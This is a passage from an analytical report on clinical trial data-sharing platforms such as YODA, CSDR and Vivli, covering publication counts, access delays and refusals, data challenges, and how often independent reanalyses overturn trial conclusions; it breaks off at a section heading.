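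The trials' own investigators wrote 1,169 (68.8%) of these later studies, and other people wrote 530. Taherifard and colleagues conclude that sharing through YODA "has fostered substantial scholarship", but their figures do not show this, because the 530 include every study by other people, regardless of how they obtained the data.

YODA reported 157 publications in January 2025. Even if all of them are among the 530 external studies, at least 373 of those studies must have used data obtained another way, such as directly from the company. YODA papers would then make up at most 9% of everything published from the trials after their main results. The team behind the comparison includes YODA's leaders and Johnson & Johnson employees, and the company helped fund it. That may explain the generous conclusion, but the counts are detailed enough for readers to judge the results for themselves.

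| Trials | Later papers by the original investigators | Later papers by others | Median citations, original investigators | Median citations, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digitalis trial, to 2016 | 34 | 41 (55%) | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| TOPCAT, published 2023 | 14 | 23 (62%) | 22 | 13 |
| 20 NHLBI studies, published 2023 | 188 | 53 (22%) | not reported | not reported |
| 4 National Cancer Institute studies, published 2023 | 65 | 2 (3%) | not reported | not reported |
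| 294 Johnson & Johnson trials, to December 2024 | 1,169 | 530 (31%) | 5.8 a year | 3.2 a year |

Outside researchers wrote most of the later papers only for the Digitalis and TOPCAT trials, both large heart-failure trials that interested many researchers. Across wider groups of trials, they wrote between 3% and 31% of the later papers. In all three comparisons of citations, papers by the trials' own investigators were cited more often.

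The gap may have causes other than the quality of the outsiders' research. Original investigators know the data best and can take the most promising questions before anyone else has access. They are also often leading figures in their field, whose papers attract citations regardless of content. Taherifard and colleagues divided each paper's citations by its age, so the insiders' earlier publication cannot explain the whole difference. The outsiders' papers also appeared in slightly less prominent journals. Still, the typical outside paper receives 3.2 citations a year, so other researchers do read and use it.

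### What outsiders can do that a trial's own team cannot

The clearest contribution of these publications is pooling data across companies. One study in Vivli's 2026 list used trials from nine drug companies to examine how survival and side effects differ between men and women with advanced cancer. Another pooled trials from Boehringer Ingelheim and Daiichi Sankyo to compare blood-thinning treatments for patients with an irregular heartbeat who had undergone a coronary procedure. Each company holds only its own trials and has little reason to pay for a study that might favour a competitor's drug.

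Other entries in the list are closer to what a trial's own investigators might have done. One team used data from a lung cancer trial to study whether antibiotics and a common type of stomach medicine interfere with immunotherapy. Others built formulas to predict which patients with diabetes will develop complications. The original investigators would probably have done some of this work themselves if they had had the time and interest.

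Publication counts are a poor measure of how much the platforms add to medical knowledge. They can overstate or understate it because they give a pooled study of nine companies' trials the same weight as a conference abstract on one trial.

### Whether the papers match the plans

Controlled access, unlike open download, requires every team to submit a plan before seeing the data, so anyone can later compare the paper with the plan. In *Assessment of Concordance Between Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project Data Requests*, Vazquez, Ross and colleagues made this comparison for 48 YODA requests up to October 2021 that had led to a journal article. None of the articles fully matched its request.

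| Part of the plan | Articles that fully matched, out of 48 |
|---|---|
| Main objective | 33 (69%) |
| Trials included | 28 (58%) |
| Primary outcomes | 31 (65%) |
| Secondary outcomes | 25 (52%) |
| Broad statistical approach | 39 (81%) |

The headline figure makes the articles look worse than the detailed results do. Most articles matched their plans on most points, and another 13 partly matched their objective. A full match required all five parts of the plan to match, so a single additional secondary outcome was enough to rule it out. One of the reported figures also seems to be wrong. Vazquez and colleagues state that only one article matched on both primary and secondary outcomes, but if 31 of 48 matched on primary outcomes and 25 on secondary outcomes, at least eight must have matched on both.

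Many of the changes probably have innocent causes. The applicants wrote their plans before seeing the data, and a trial may not have measured what they needed. The most common reason for a mismatch, in 17 cases, was that the article used fewer trials than the team had requested.

Dropping trials can still distort a result. Suppose a team requests ten trials of equal size, and the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by 20% in six of them and has no effect in the other four. The average reduction is 12%. If the team publishes only the six favourable trials, the average rises to 20%, and a reader who hasn't seen the original request can't tell that four trials are missing. Changing the outcome can also distort a result. A team that planned to study deaths but published on hospital admissions may have had a good reason, or may have picked the outcome that gave a clear result.

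Advocates of sharing wanted outsiders to expose this kind of selective reporting in companies' trials, so it matters if outsiders' own papers can be suspected of it too. Vazquez and colleagues recommend that authors explain any departures from their requests, and that journal reviewers compare each paper with its request. This would take little effort, since YODA posts the requests on its website. Until such checks are routine, a paper based on shared data deserves the same caution as any other analysis whose authors could change their plan after seeing the results.

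### What citations can and cannot measure

Papers from shared data are cited about as often as comparable research. Half of 224 articles from the NHLBI repository had enough citations to rank in the top 34% of papers on the same subject from the same year, which is better than the average for their field. Anthony and colleagues report equivalent figures of 28.3% for articles from the repository's observational studies and 29% for a random sample of all research that the institute had supported. The differences were not statistically significant.

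Anthony and colleagues then compared 89 papers based on CSDR and YODA data with other articles from the same journals, matching each paper with one usually printed just before or after it. By April 2020, the papers from shared data had a median of three citations and the others had four. The median Altmetric Attention Score, which combines mentions in social media, news and policy documents, was 5.9 for the shared-data papers and 2.8 for the others. Chance could explain both differences.

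Matching articles by journal makes any advantage hard to find, because two articles in the same journal have passed the same editors, who choose papers partly for their expected interest. If data sharing helped researchers get into better journals, this comparison would hide the benefit. The sample was also small, and some papers were only a few months old. The study therefore rules out a large advantage in attention over similar articles, but not a modest one.

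A more basic limitation is that citations do not show why anyone cited a paper. Anthony and colleagues found six shared-data papers that policy documents had cited, and looked up each citation. A review by NICE, which advises the English health service on treatments, had listed one of the papers only among the studies it excluded. Another document had cited a reanalysis to argue for open data, rather than for its findings about the drug.

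### Evidence of effects on guidelines and care

The other four papers (4.5% of the 89) informed health policy, or at least the evidence behind it. Two appeared in a World Health Organization series on the immunology of vaccination, one in NICE's guidance on psoriatic arthritis, and one in a document from the Dutch national vaccination programme.

The true share may be higher, because guideline committees often take years to revise their advice, the search ended in April 2020, and Altmetric may have missed some documents. Policy documents rarely cited the comparison articles either, so the low share reflects how seldom they cite medical papers in general more than anything specific to shared data. Ross told an NIH audience in 2024 that some YODA studies had affected health policies and guidelines, but he did not name them in his slides. He also listed the share of papers cited in clinical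 guidelines among the questions for the study that Taherifard and colleagues later carried out, though their published summary does not include that figure.

The committee may also have cited a paper for a recommendation it would have made anyway. To show an effect on patients, researchers would have to trace a finding from the shared data to a change in treatment, and then to better health. Hardly any studies have attempted this.

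The closest case so far concerns antidepressants. A team led by Andrea Cipriani at the University of Oxford obtained trial data from Lilly, GSK and Lundbeck through Vivli. It proposed a network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments at once, including pairs that no trial has tested against each other. Vivli lists an April 2026 *JAMA* paper among the request's results. The paper reports a trial of PETRUSHKA, a computer tool that helps doctors and patients choose an antidepressant.

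The University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026) describes PETRUSHKA, a tool that combines clinical and demographic details with the patient's preferences, especially about side effects. The trial randomly assigned 540 adults in Brazil, Canada and the UK to the tool or to usual care. After eight weeks, 17% of patients whose doctors used the tool had stopped taking their antidepressant, compared with 27% of those who received usual care.

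The tool group also reported less depression after 24 weeks, but that result is weaker. The patients knew whether they had used the tool, which can affect how people rate their own mood, and fewer than half of each group supplied a depression score at that point.

PETRUSHKA is still much better evidence of a benefit to patients than a citation count, because a randomised trial measured what happened to patients. It is harder to judge how much data sharing contributed. The University of Oxford describes the tool as drawing on both clinical trials and real-world data, and does not separate out what the records obtained through Vivli added. A version built only from published averages might have worked nearly as well, or it might have been unable to tailor its advice to individual patients. The trial cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it compared the tool with usual care.

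## Is low use a sign of low demand or of obstacles to access?

Shared trial data may get little use because few researchers want them, or want them enough to finish a project. Or researchers may want the data but run into delays, refusals, contract problems and missing trials. Anyone who writes access rules needs to know which explanation is right, because easier access would raise use a good deal if obstacles are the cause, but hardly at all if demand is low.

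If low use is due to weak demand, even trial data that are easy to obtain should attract few users, and people who have never used shared data should mostly say they had no need to. If it is due to obstacles, many people should request data and fail to get them, and use should rise wherever access becomes easier. Platform records can only partly test these predictions because they leave out people who never applied because they expected a long wait. The explanations also overlap, since a researcher with a mild interest in a trial may put up with a week of paperwork but not six months.

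### How long researchers wait

CSDR publishes waiting times for the 47 proposals it received in 2021.

| Stage | Mean (months) | Median (months) | Range (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks by the Wellcome Trust and the sponsor | 2 | 1.6 | 0–6 |
| Independent panel | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5–2.3 |
| Contract | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0–4.3 |
| Data preparation | 0.7 (apparently an error) | 2.6 | 0.7–3.6 |
| Submission to access, four proposals only | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.7 upwards |

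The total of about five months is based on four proposals. If the other teams were still waiting when CSDR did the calculation, those four were the quickest, and the typical wait was longer. The reported mean for data preparation can't be right, because it equals the shortest time in the range while the median is almost four times as long.

A team with secure salaries can tolerate a wait of five or six months, since a project takes about three years from request to publication. The wait is a bigger problem for a student with a year to finish a thesis, or for a team that needs the data before it can apply for a grant.

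CSDR says that the contract stage goes much faster when a university accepts the standard terms. Of the 484 proposals that the panel had approved by April 2024, 64 had ended at the contract stage, only four of them because the researchers would not agree to the terms. In the other 60, the researchers withdrew or stopped replying, and some may have given up on a negotiation between lawyers.

### Refusals and withdrawals

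Only about a third of the 339 CSDR proposals that ended before anyone received data were refused. Sponsors turned down 26, and the panel rejected or sent back 91. In 218 cases (64%), the applicants withdrew or stopped answering, and CSDR does not publish their reasons. Its figures therefore don't distinguish teams that gave up after months of questions, which would be evidence of an obstacle, from teams that lost interest, which would be evidence of weak demand. Vivli's totals also omit the reasons, and they show about three times as many withdrawals as denials.

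The sponsors' own refusals look mostly reasonable. CSDR's list, *Did Not Meet Requirements*, gives reasons for refusing about 25 proposals. Ten did not request anonymised patient-level data, and three needed information that the trials had not collected. Four competed with the company's own publication plans. That reason is harder to defend, since a company can use it to delay unwelcome research. GSK turned down two because the teams did not plan to publish their models and code for broad non-commercial use.

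Vivli lists its denied requests up to April 2026, with a separate entry for each company that declined. In about 75 entries, legal, contractual or consent terms prevented sharing, and Roche accounts for more than half of these. In about 40, the request fell outside the company's sharing policy, and in about 25, the trial had not collected the data the team needed. Only three entries give a commercial or litigious aim as the reason.

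Some of these requests were probably never serious projects, such as one whose title is just a trial's registration number. A few were attempts to check published results. Pfizer declined a reanalysis of a trial that had compared two antifungal drugs, and Regeneron declined to supply data from two trials to a team that wanted to reanalyse survival in major cancer trials. Researchers propose so few reanalyses that a handful of refusals could block a noticeable share of them.

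### Trials that are not on the list

Sponsors refuse far more often when researchers ask for trials that a platform does not list. By September 2022, researchers had asked CSDR's sponsors for 1,791 such trials. The sponsors had refused 1,034 (58%), agreed to 726 (41%), and were still considering most of the rest. GSK agreed to 71% and Eisai to 9%.

Researchers' enquiries about unlisted trials are the best evidence of unmet demand in any platform's records. For comparison, researchers had requested 1,457 of CSDR's listed trials by January 2019. However, a few large pooling projects may account for many of the unlisted trials, and the count may include a trial twice if two teams asked about it.

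Data on the newest drugs are among the hardest to get. *A 10-year update to the principles for clinical trial data sharing* reports that outsiders cannot request about half of the patient-level data for newly registered medicines. Some companies wait until long-term follow-up ends, or until both US and European regulators have approved the drug, before sharing data. Others say that the patients never consented to sharing. These are often the trials that doctors would most like checked, because they are deciding whether to start prescribing the drug.

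However, an inquiry does not always reflect a firm plan. At YODA, only about a fifth of the inquiries about unlisted trials had led to a request by August 2018, even though the company could offer most of those trials. Some of the people who asked had presumably lost interest by the time they got an answer.

The platforms hold few academic trials. *Sharing individual participant data* (Rydzewska, Stewart and Tierney, 2022) cites a count in which academic funders had supplied 10 of the 3,374 trials on CSDR. Cost is one likely reason. *Obtaining and managing data sets for individual participant data meta-analysis* (Ventresca, Schünemann and colleagues, 2020) reports that academic researchers could expect to pay CSDR $30,000 to $50,000 a year to list up to 20 trials. Vivli charged $2,000 to $4,500 per trial.

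These fees come on top of the work of anonymising and documenting the data. A company can spread that work over hundreds of trials, but a university team may have no money left and no statistician who remembers the trial. Ventresca and colleagues describe some trial teams that refused to share older data because preparing them would have taken too much time and money.

### Assembling data from many trials

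Obstacles matter most to teams that want to pool trials, because one missing or incompatible data set can weaken the whole analysis. Ventresca and colleagues identified 19 trials, with 10,032 participants, for their meta-analysis of individual participant data on heparin, a blood thinner, in people with cancer. They needed six and a half years to collect and analyse the data.

The reviewers took between four months and four years to obtain individual data sets. All the trial teams eventually replied, some only after repeated emails, faxes and phone calls. One team refused because it was still analysing its data, and another could not convert its records to a shareable electronic format. The reviewers gave up on three more trials for lack of time and resources. They were left without data on 1,763 participants, 18% of the total.

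CSDR, the platform that supplied two of the trials, was one of the quicker routes. Each application took less than an hour to fill in and about four months to process. Most of the project's delay came from dealing with individual trial teams and from changes in sponsors' policies, which forced the reviewers to amend contracts they had already signed.

Ventresca and colleagues mention two other teams that did worse. One obtained data from one trial out of ten, and the other abandoned its project with 40% of the data it needed. Only a quarter of the IPD meta-analyses published between 1987 and 2015 had data from every trial they identified, and that share did not increase over the period. These teams had already decided to do the work, so weak demand cannot explain why they failed to get all the data.

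Rydzewska and colleagues, who have long experience of such reviews, find that contracts are getting harder to negotiate even though trial investigators have become more willing to share data. Lawyers for both sides now take part. Standard platform contracts avoid much of the bargaining, but they usually forbid a team to move data between secure workspaces.

Suppose ten trials of the same blood-pressure pill sit in three separate workspaces. A team can calculate the pill's average effect in each trial, export the ten results and combine them. But it cannot put all the patients' data in one table, which it would need to build a formula that predicts who will benefit. It may also be unable to define "stroke" in the same way across the trials, if one company has removed the dates or recorded the event differently. Ventresca and colleagues could analyse one of their trials only in a secure portal,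 and moving the other trials' data there could have required permission from each sponsor.

The COVID-19 pandemic was an unusually clear test because pooled data were obviously and urgently needed. *Sharing of Individual Participant-Level Data by Trialists of Randomized Clinical Trials* describes how Esmail, Kapp and colleagues tried to obtain the records of 229 trials of COVID-19 drugs for a meta-analysis whose funders included the World Health Organization. They emailed the trials' authors, sent at least two reminders over nine months, and searched Vivli, YODA, CSDR and other repositories.

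By the end of December 2021, the team had received data from 56 (24%) of the trials whose data it had requested. It received data from 42 (30%) of the 142 trials whose papers included a statement of willingness to share. The rate was lowest, at 14%, for trials with only public or nonprofit funding, compared with 21% for those with only private funding. Some authors were no doubt overworked, and others may still have been writing papers from their data. Even so, a well-funded team with an important question failed to get data from about three-quarters of the trials.

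Requests outside the pandemic were no more successful. For *Data sharing statements*, a study of journal policies, researchers emailed 419 authors who had stated that their data were available on request. Only 137 replied, and 43 (10% of the 419) were able or willing to share what the researchers needed to replicate the main result. Another 49 agreed to share it under certain conditions.

### The heart and cancer institutes compared

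If obstacles hold back use, a central repository should produce more outside research than a system in which each team controls access to its own data. A comparison of 77 studies from the heart institute (NHLBI) with 77 from the cancer institute (NCI) seems to confirm this. 26% of the NHLBI studies were shared, compared with 5% of the NCI studies, and outside researchers produced 53 papers from the NHLBI data and two from the NCI data.

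Rowhani-Farid and colleagues matched the studies on completion date, number of participants and cost, so the difference can't be explained by one institute's studies being much larger or older. But matching cannot adjust for differences that nobody measured, such as how many outsiders study heart failure rather than cancer, how similar the trials in each field are, or how freely investigators in each field cooperate. The match was also imperfect, because 53 of the cancer studies had tested an intervention, compared with 41 of the heart studies. The rest had only observed people.

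The difference in sharing is too large to be due to chance, but the comparison may exaggerate it, because private sharing between research groups is harder to detect than sharing through a central repository. The researchers learned that two of the cancer studies had shared data only because they wrote to the investigators, and they wrote to just 14. If the same proportion of all 77 had shared privately, the cancer institute's total would be about 11 instead of four, still well short of the heart institute's 20.

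The gap in publications is much less certain. Six of the 77 heart studies had led to at least one outside paper, compared with two of the 77 cancer studies, and chance could easily explain that difference. The gap in total papers, 53 against two, looks more decisive mainly because of one popular trial, TOPCAT.

The comparison also contains some evidence of weak demand. Fourteen of the 20 heart studies that had shared data had no outside papers. *The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute data* cites an earlier count in which 35% of the trials in the heart institute's repository had led to a publication within five years of release. The institute had already prepared those data sets and no company was blocking access, yet most led to no publication in that time. Outsiders had requested data from nearly all of the repository's trials by 2016, so there was a shortage of finished projects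 more than of interest.

### Why researchers do not use shared data

The most direct way to separate the explanations is to ask people why they don't use shared data. *Data sharing and reuse in clinical research* (Waithira, Mukaka and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 643 researchers and data professionals, conducted between 2021 and 2022 with a focus on low- and middle-income countries. Of the 295 who had never used other people's data, 53% said they had not needed to. Another 22% had struggled to find the data they wanted, and 12.5% had found them but could not get access.

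Respondents who had not used shared data most often said they had no need for it, but many had trouble finding or getting it. If all of them had succeeded, the share of respondents who had used shared data would have risen from 54% to about 70%. The survey covered all kinds of clinical data and recruited people through professional networks and social media, so these figures are only a rough guide to trial platforms. Some respondents may also have said they had no need because they did not know what data were available.

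People who had used shared data complained most about finding it. About 79% had trouble finding data, and 48% said this had a moderate or high impact on their plans. More than half could not get some data because the holder refused, but only 27% reported a moderate or high impact from refusals.

Lack of funding is harder to classify as either low demand or an obstacle to access. About two-thirds of the early approved projects had no direct funding, and many early YODA users never finished what Ross called an extra project. Researchers in that position want the data but can work on them only in their spare time, so they show both real interest and weak demand. More generous access rules would not help them much, because they lack paid time to do the work.

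Nobody seems to have tested whether grants would fix this. Waithira and colleagues asked respondents to rate remedies from 1 to 5, and financial assistance scored 3.6, well below the 4.4 for information on where to find data. Lack of resources had a moderate or high impact on 24% of data users. These answers suggest that money matters but is not what researchers feel they lack most. However, people who had given up for lack of money may have been less likely to answer.

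Access does not guarantee a result. Ross, Ritchie and colleagues (2016), in *Data sharing through an NIH central database repository*, surveyed people who had obtained data from the heart institute's repository. Half had completed their projects, and 67% of those had published, though some of the others had received their data only recently.

### What happened when organisers prepared the data and offered prizes

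The *New England Journal of Medicine* launched the SPRINT contest in 2016, using records from a trial comparing intensive with standard treatment of high blood pressure. About 200 teams from 107 institutions in 26 countries passed the qualifying round, according to Boston University's *MED Students Place Second in NEJM Major International Data Challenge*, and 143 submitted an entry. In all of 2016, CSDR received 92 proposals, for thousands of trials.

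According to NEJM's *SPRINT Data Analysis Challenge* (2016), applicants to the contest still needed a data use agreement and either approval or an exemption from an ethics board. Teams could apply from mid-September for data that the organisers would release on 1 November. So researchers will accept a fair amount of bureaucracy when the data are attractive, the steps are clear and they know when access will begin.

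The chance to present work at a meeting run by a leading journal probably attracted entrants, especially young researchers, more than the prize money did. Casey, in *New England Journal of Medicine seeks participants*, gives the prizes as $5,000, $2,500 and $1,000, or an average of about $60 per entry. The second-place team was a medical student and six friends.

The winning entries were mostly practical tools. The third-placed team, from Stanford, built a score to identify patients likely to benefit from intensive treatment and unlikely to be harmed (Stanford Medicine, *Team led by Basu wins third place in data analysis contest*, 2017). Some entrants planned to publish, but there seems to be no count of how many of the 143 entries became papers, and no record of whether any doctors used the tools.

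One losing entrant, Dale Lehman, gave a much less happy account on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog (2018). Lehman counted 279 teams at the start, so about half never submitted an entry. He had found that the benefit of intensive treatment depended heavily on whether patients had missed scheduled visits, so he asked for the trial's data on how reliably they took their pills. The organisers refused because the original paper had not used those data, but he later found that some of the trial's investigators had used them in another paper. Lehman calls himself a sore loser, but he has a specific complaint, which is that the organisers asked for new findings and withheld the data he needed to pursue one.

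The organisers of the prostate cancer challenge did more of the work for entrants by combining and cleaning data from four large trials, and 549 people registered to predict how long patients would survive. Laajala, Guinney and Costello (2017), in *Community mining of open clinical trial data*, report that more than half of the 50 final models did significantly better than a leading existing one. A Finnish team won by combining many simpler models. Half of the teams found that a blood test for liver damage helped to predict survival, which the organisers present as a new finding.

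Guinney, Wang and colleagues (2017) published this work in a major journal as *Prediction of overall survival for patients with metastatic castration-resistant prostate cancer*. Laajala and colleagues conclude that a large research community is waiting for such data. However, they helped to run the challenge, and the organisers also supplied the scoring system and the publicity.

Neither contest measured demand for checking published results. The SPRINT contest's organisers asked for novel findings, which led Gelman to wonder whether medicine already had too much novelty and too little reproducibility. The prostate cancer contest provided data only from the trials' comparison groups, so no entrant could test whether the experimental drugs worked.

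### How far the evidence separates the explanations

By a rough calculation, CSDR's procedures have prevented at most about half of the published projects the platform could have led to. It had received 757 proposals by April 2024, or about 70 a year over almost 11 years. If every proposal had led to data access, and 68% of those projects had published, there would eventually be about 515 published projects instead of the 255 or so that now seem likely. The true loss is probably smaller, since many of the failed proposals were weak or asked for data that did not exist. Even if every proposal had led to access, 70 a year would be few for a site with more than 3,000 trials.

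Weak demand better explains the low use of single trials that a platform already lists, if weak demand includes a lack of paid time as well as a lack of interest. Obstacles are clearly the larger problem for pooled analyses and trials of new drugs, because researchers have repeatedly asked for those data and failed to get them.

No one knows how many people never applied because they expected trouble. A platform could estimate this by preparing data from a random selection of its trials in advance, offering quick access to them, and comparing how often people request those trials and the rest. It could also give half of the applicants small grants to see whether money helps them finish. No platform appears to have tried either approach.

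## How often do independent reanalyses overturn the original conclusions?

Published reanalyses of clinical trials contradict the original conclusion about a third of the time. But researchers overturned none of the original conclusions of 30 trials in three completed projects where they chose the trials in advance, asked for the data and reran every main analysis they could. These results are compatible because people rarely choose trials to reanalyse at random, and because repeating an analysis is less likely to change the conclusion than using a different one.

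In this section, a reanalysis overturns a conclusion if it implies a different answer about whether, or in which patients, doctors should use a treatment. A small change in the numbers does not count.

### The 2014 survey of published reanalyses

The figure of a third comes from *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data* (2014). Ebrahim, Sohani and colleagues searched MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's index of medical papers, for every reanalysis listed up to 9 March 2014. Each paper had to use patient-level data from a published randomised trial and test the same hypothesis as the original paper, which ruled out meta-analyses and studies of new questions.

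Such papers turned out to be very rare. Stanford University's announcement of the survey, *Re-analysis of clinical trial data can change conclusions, say researchers* (Conger, 2014), reports that the team screened nearly 3,000 articles and read 226 in full. The team found 36 papers, containing 37 reanalyses, from more than three decades of research.

Thirteen of the 37 reanalyses (35%) led to a different conclusion about treatment. Nine implied that doctors should treat more patients than the original paper had suggested, three that they should treat different patients, and one that they should treat fewer. Only the last clearly exposed an overpraised drug, so the survey does not support the expectation that reanalysis mainly does this.

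The reason may be that at least one original author took part in 32 of the 37 reanalyses. Investigators disappointed by their trial's results have a motive to look again for a benefit, though the survey does not establish that this happened.

Only five reanalyses came from entirely independent authors. Two used public data, two got the data by asking, and the fifth's source was unclear. 2 Minute Medicine's *Conclusions can change following reanalysis of randomized clinical trial data* reports no statistically significant association between independence and a changed conclusion (odds ratio 0.3, where 1 would mean no association; 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 2.11).

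Those figures are possible only if the 13 changed conclusions came from three of the five independent reanalyses (60%) and 10 of the other 32 (31%). The survey includes only five cases of outsiders checking other people's trials, so the 60% has a confidence interval from about 15% to 95% and could easily be a fluke.

Eighteen reanalyses used a different statistical approach than the original, and 12 defined or measured the outcome differently. Four reversed the direction of the treatment's effect, two changed its size and four changed whether it was statistically significant. These changes explain at most 10 of the 13 new conclusions, so at least three must have rested on subtler differences.

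One of the two reanalysed trials that Conger describes tested sclerotherapy, in which doctors inject chemicals into bleeding veins in the oesophagus to make the blood clot. The original paper concluded that the treatment reduced deaths but did not prevent further bleeding. The reanalysis used a different statistical model of risk and concluded that the treatment prevented further bleeding but did not reduce deaths, which would make it best suited to patients who bleed again.

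The other trial compared two dosing schedules for a drug that stimulates red blood cell production in people with anaemia. Its conclusion changed when the investigators updated the haemoglobin level at which treatment should start.

Neither example shows that the original team made a mistake. In the anaemia trial the standard had changed, and in the sclerotherapy trial a reader would have to decide which model was better. John Ioannidis of Stanford, the survey's senior author, told Conger that a different result did not necessarily mean the original study was biased or falsified. Some reanalyses did find plain errors, such as including patients whom the trial should have excluded. In a later conference abstract, *Meta-epidemiology of re-analyses of randomized controlled trial data*, the survey team warned that reanalysis can help to check results but "may also cause confusion".

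### Reanalyses that the search missed

In a letter to *JAMA*, the emergency physicians Timothy Platts-Mills and Christopher Jones objected that the survey had missed some reanalyses, possibly many. The survey's search covered only papers that MEDLINE classed as clinical trials, and MEDLINE often classes a reanalysis as a journal article instead. They gave the example of a 1995 trial of a clot-dissolving drug for stroke. A review had identified at least seven reanalyses of it, all of which met the survey's criteria, but the search had found none of them.

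In their 2015 reply, *Reanalyses of Trial Results*, Ebrahim and Ioannidis accepted that a broader search would catch more reanalyses. But it would have returned 112,330 papers to screen, so they ran a simplified search instead and found eligible reanalyses of four more trials, including the stroke trial. One reanalysis suggested that more patients might benefit from a blood thinner during a heart procedure, and another that a programme for homeless people with mental illness might suit some groups better than others. The reply does not describe a change in conclusion for the other two trials.

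Adding one reanalysis for each of the four trials brings the total to 41, of which 15 (37%) changed the original conclusion. Counting all seven reanalyses of the stroke trial separately raises the total to about 47 and puts the share between 32% and 47%, depending on how many of the seven changed the conclusion. The objection therefore suggests that the survey counted too few reanalyses, but it gives little reason to doubt the figure of a third.

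It does weaken Ebrahim and Ioannidis's claim that published reanalyses "almost always" involve the original authors. Independent authors or committees carried out two of the four reanalyses that the pair had just found, bringing the combined total to seven of 41, or about one in six.

Their most important concession, at the end of the reply, was that they suspected the share of reanalyses reporting a different result would fall if there were more interest in publishing reanalyses regardless of their results.

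### Why 35% is not the error rate of trials

Stanford's announcement opened by saying that as many as a third of published randomised trials could be reanalysed in ways that modify their conclusions. The survey cannot support this, because its 37 reanalyses are far from a random sample of trials. Later in the announcement, Ioannidis says the high share "may be partly an artifact", because a reanalysis that only confirms the original would have great difficulty getting published.

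Selection affects both which trials are reanalysed and which reanalyses are published, and the two effects multiply. Suppose that a careful reanalysis would overturn the conclusions of 50 trials out of 1,000. Something looks odd in many of those 50 papers, so researchers reanalyse 20 of them. They also reanalyse 80 of the other 950. Journals then publish 16 of the 20 reanalyses that contradict the original conclusions but only 30 of the 80 that confirm them, partly because some authors don't submit confirmations.

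| | Conclusion overturned | Conclusion holds | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trials | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Trials that someone reanalyses | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Reanalyses that reach print | 16 | 30 | 35% |

In this example, a reader who sees only the published papers finds a rate of 35%, the same as in the survey, although the true rate is 5%. A true rate of 15% with weaker selection would give the same result, so the example does not prove that the true rate is 5%.

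The few reanalyses from data-sharing platforms suggest that this kind of selection occurs. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* (Siebert, Gaba and colleagues, 2022) examined the three reanalyses among 88 papers from shared data. One contradicted the original paper, one suggested that the original had overestimated the benefit of treatment, and one agreed with the original. The contradicted paper described an antidepressant trial that critics already distrusted, which is presumably why it was reanalysed.

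Selection can also make overturned conclusions look rarer than they are. Original authors took part in most of the surveyed reanalyses, and few people want to report that their own paper was wrong. A team that knows its trial has a serious flaw may also refuse to release the data, which keeps the worst cases from being published. The preference for surprising results is probably stronger than these effects, but neither can be measured from the survey.

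### Audits that chose the trials first

Researchers can avoid this problem by selecting trials with a fixed rule, requesting the data for all of them and reporting every result. Three completed audits have done this. Florian Naudet, a psychiatrist and methods researcher at the University of Rennes, co-wrote all three, so they share a general approach and are less independent of one another than audits by separate groups would be.

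In *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals*, Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues (2018) chose *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine* because both required trial authors to share their data. They found 37 trials submitted after the rules took effect and published between 2013 and 2016. They received usable data for 17 (46%), well below the 80% they had set as the threshold for an effective policy.

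One researcher then repeated each trial's main analysis exactly as the paper described it, and consulted a statistician about any discrepancy. Fourteen of the 17 trials (82%) came out the same on every primary outcome. The other three each failed in a different way:

- In a trial of a brief therapy for people who had attempted suicide, the paper described an analysis that counted only each patient's first new attempt. The computer code had counted repeat attempts by the same patient as if they came from different people. Correcting this left the estimate unchanged, at an 83% lower risk with the therapy, and made it only slightly less precise.
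- In a trial of electrical brain stimulation for back pain, some numbers did not match, and in one analysis the auditors counted one more patient than the paper had. An estimated difference in pain rose from 3 points to just over 5, but chance could still explain it, so the treatment still had no convincing benefit.
- In the remaining trial, the paper did not explain how the investigators had adjusted their results, and they did not answer when the team asked.

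Naudet and colleagues were able to reanalyse 16 of the 37 trials in their audit, with 47 primary analyses between them, and none gave a different conclusion. They also reanalysed three trials submitted before the rules applied, with the same result. However, most of the 37 trials had no industry funding, so the audit is weak evidence about the company trials that make up most of the data-sharing platforms' holdings.

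Surgeons were much less forthcoming. For *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*, Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues (2022) requested data from 130 trials in ten leading surgical journals. Half had appeared before July 2018, when the medical journal editors' rule on data-sharing statements took effect, and half afterwards. The team received data for four trials (3%), two from each half. Five papers had promised data on request, but the team could not reach any of their authors.

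Bergeat and colleagues reproduced the results of all four trials, apart from minor numerical differences. In one trial, the data contained 192 patients, but the paper had reported 193, and its authors did not reply to a question about the difference.

Siebert and colleagues used an official source to list the main trials behind new medicines that the European Union approved between 2017 and 2019, which makes their audit the most relevant to drug companies. They randomly sampled 62 of the 292 trials and wrote to the 40 sponsors to ask for the data. They received data for 10 trials (16%), with a median wait of 253 days.

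This was a harder test than repeating a published method. The analyst had the data but had to work out an analysis from the trial's protocol, without seeing the results, the detailed analysis plan or the computer code. Two colleagues then compared the analyst's results with the official ones. If the conclusions seemed to differ, the analyst could look at the company's analysis plan, correct any discrepancy and try again.

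All 10 trials passed, but five did so only after that second step. Some results still differed. In one trial of esketamine, a nasal spray for depression, the reanalysis found an effect of 0.57 standard deviations, while the company had reported 0.45. In one comparison of the diabetes drug semaglutide, the two analyses found effects of 1.05 and 0.82. The semaglutide company said that anonymising the records had made an exact match impossible. The auditors judged that the drugs looked effective either way.

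The sample is also less varied than 10 trials might suggest, because three tested esketamine and two tested semaglutide. Three of the 10 trials had no comparison group. The analyst also knew that regulators had approved all these drugs, so positive results would not have been surprising.

| Audit | Trials requested | Usable data | Conclusion held | Conclusion overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, 2018 | 37 | 17 (46%) | 16, including 2 with errors | 0 |
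| Surgical journals, 2022 | 130 | 4 (3%) | 4 | 0 |
| European drug approvals, 2022 | 62 | 10 (16%) | 10, including 5 after a second step | 0 |
| All three | 229 | 31 (14%) | 30 | 0 |

### How much 30 trials can rule out

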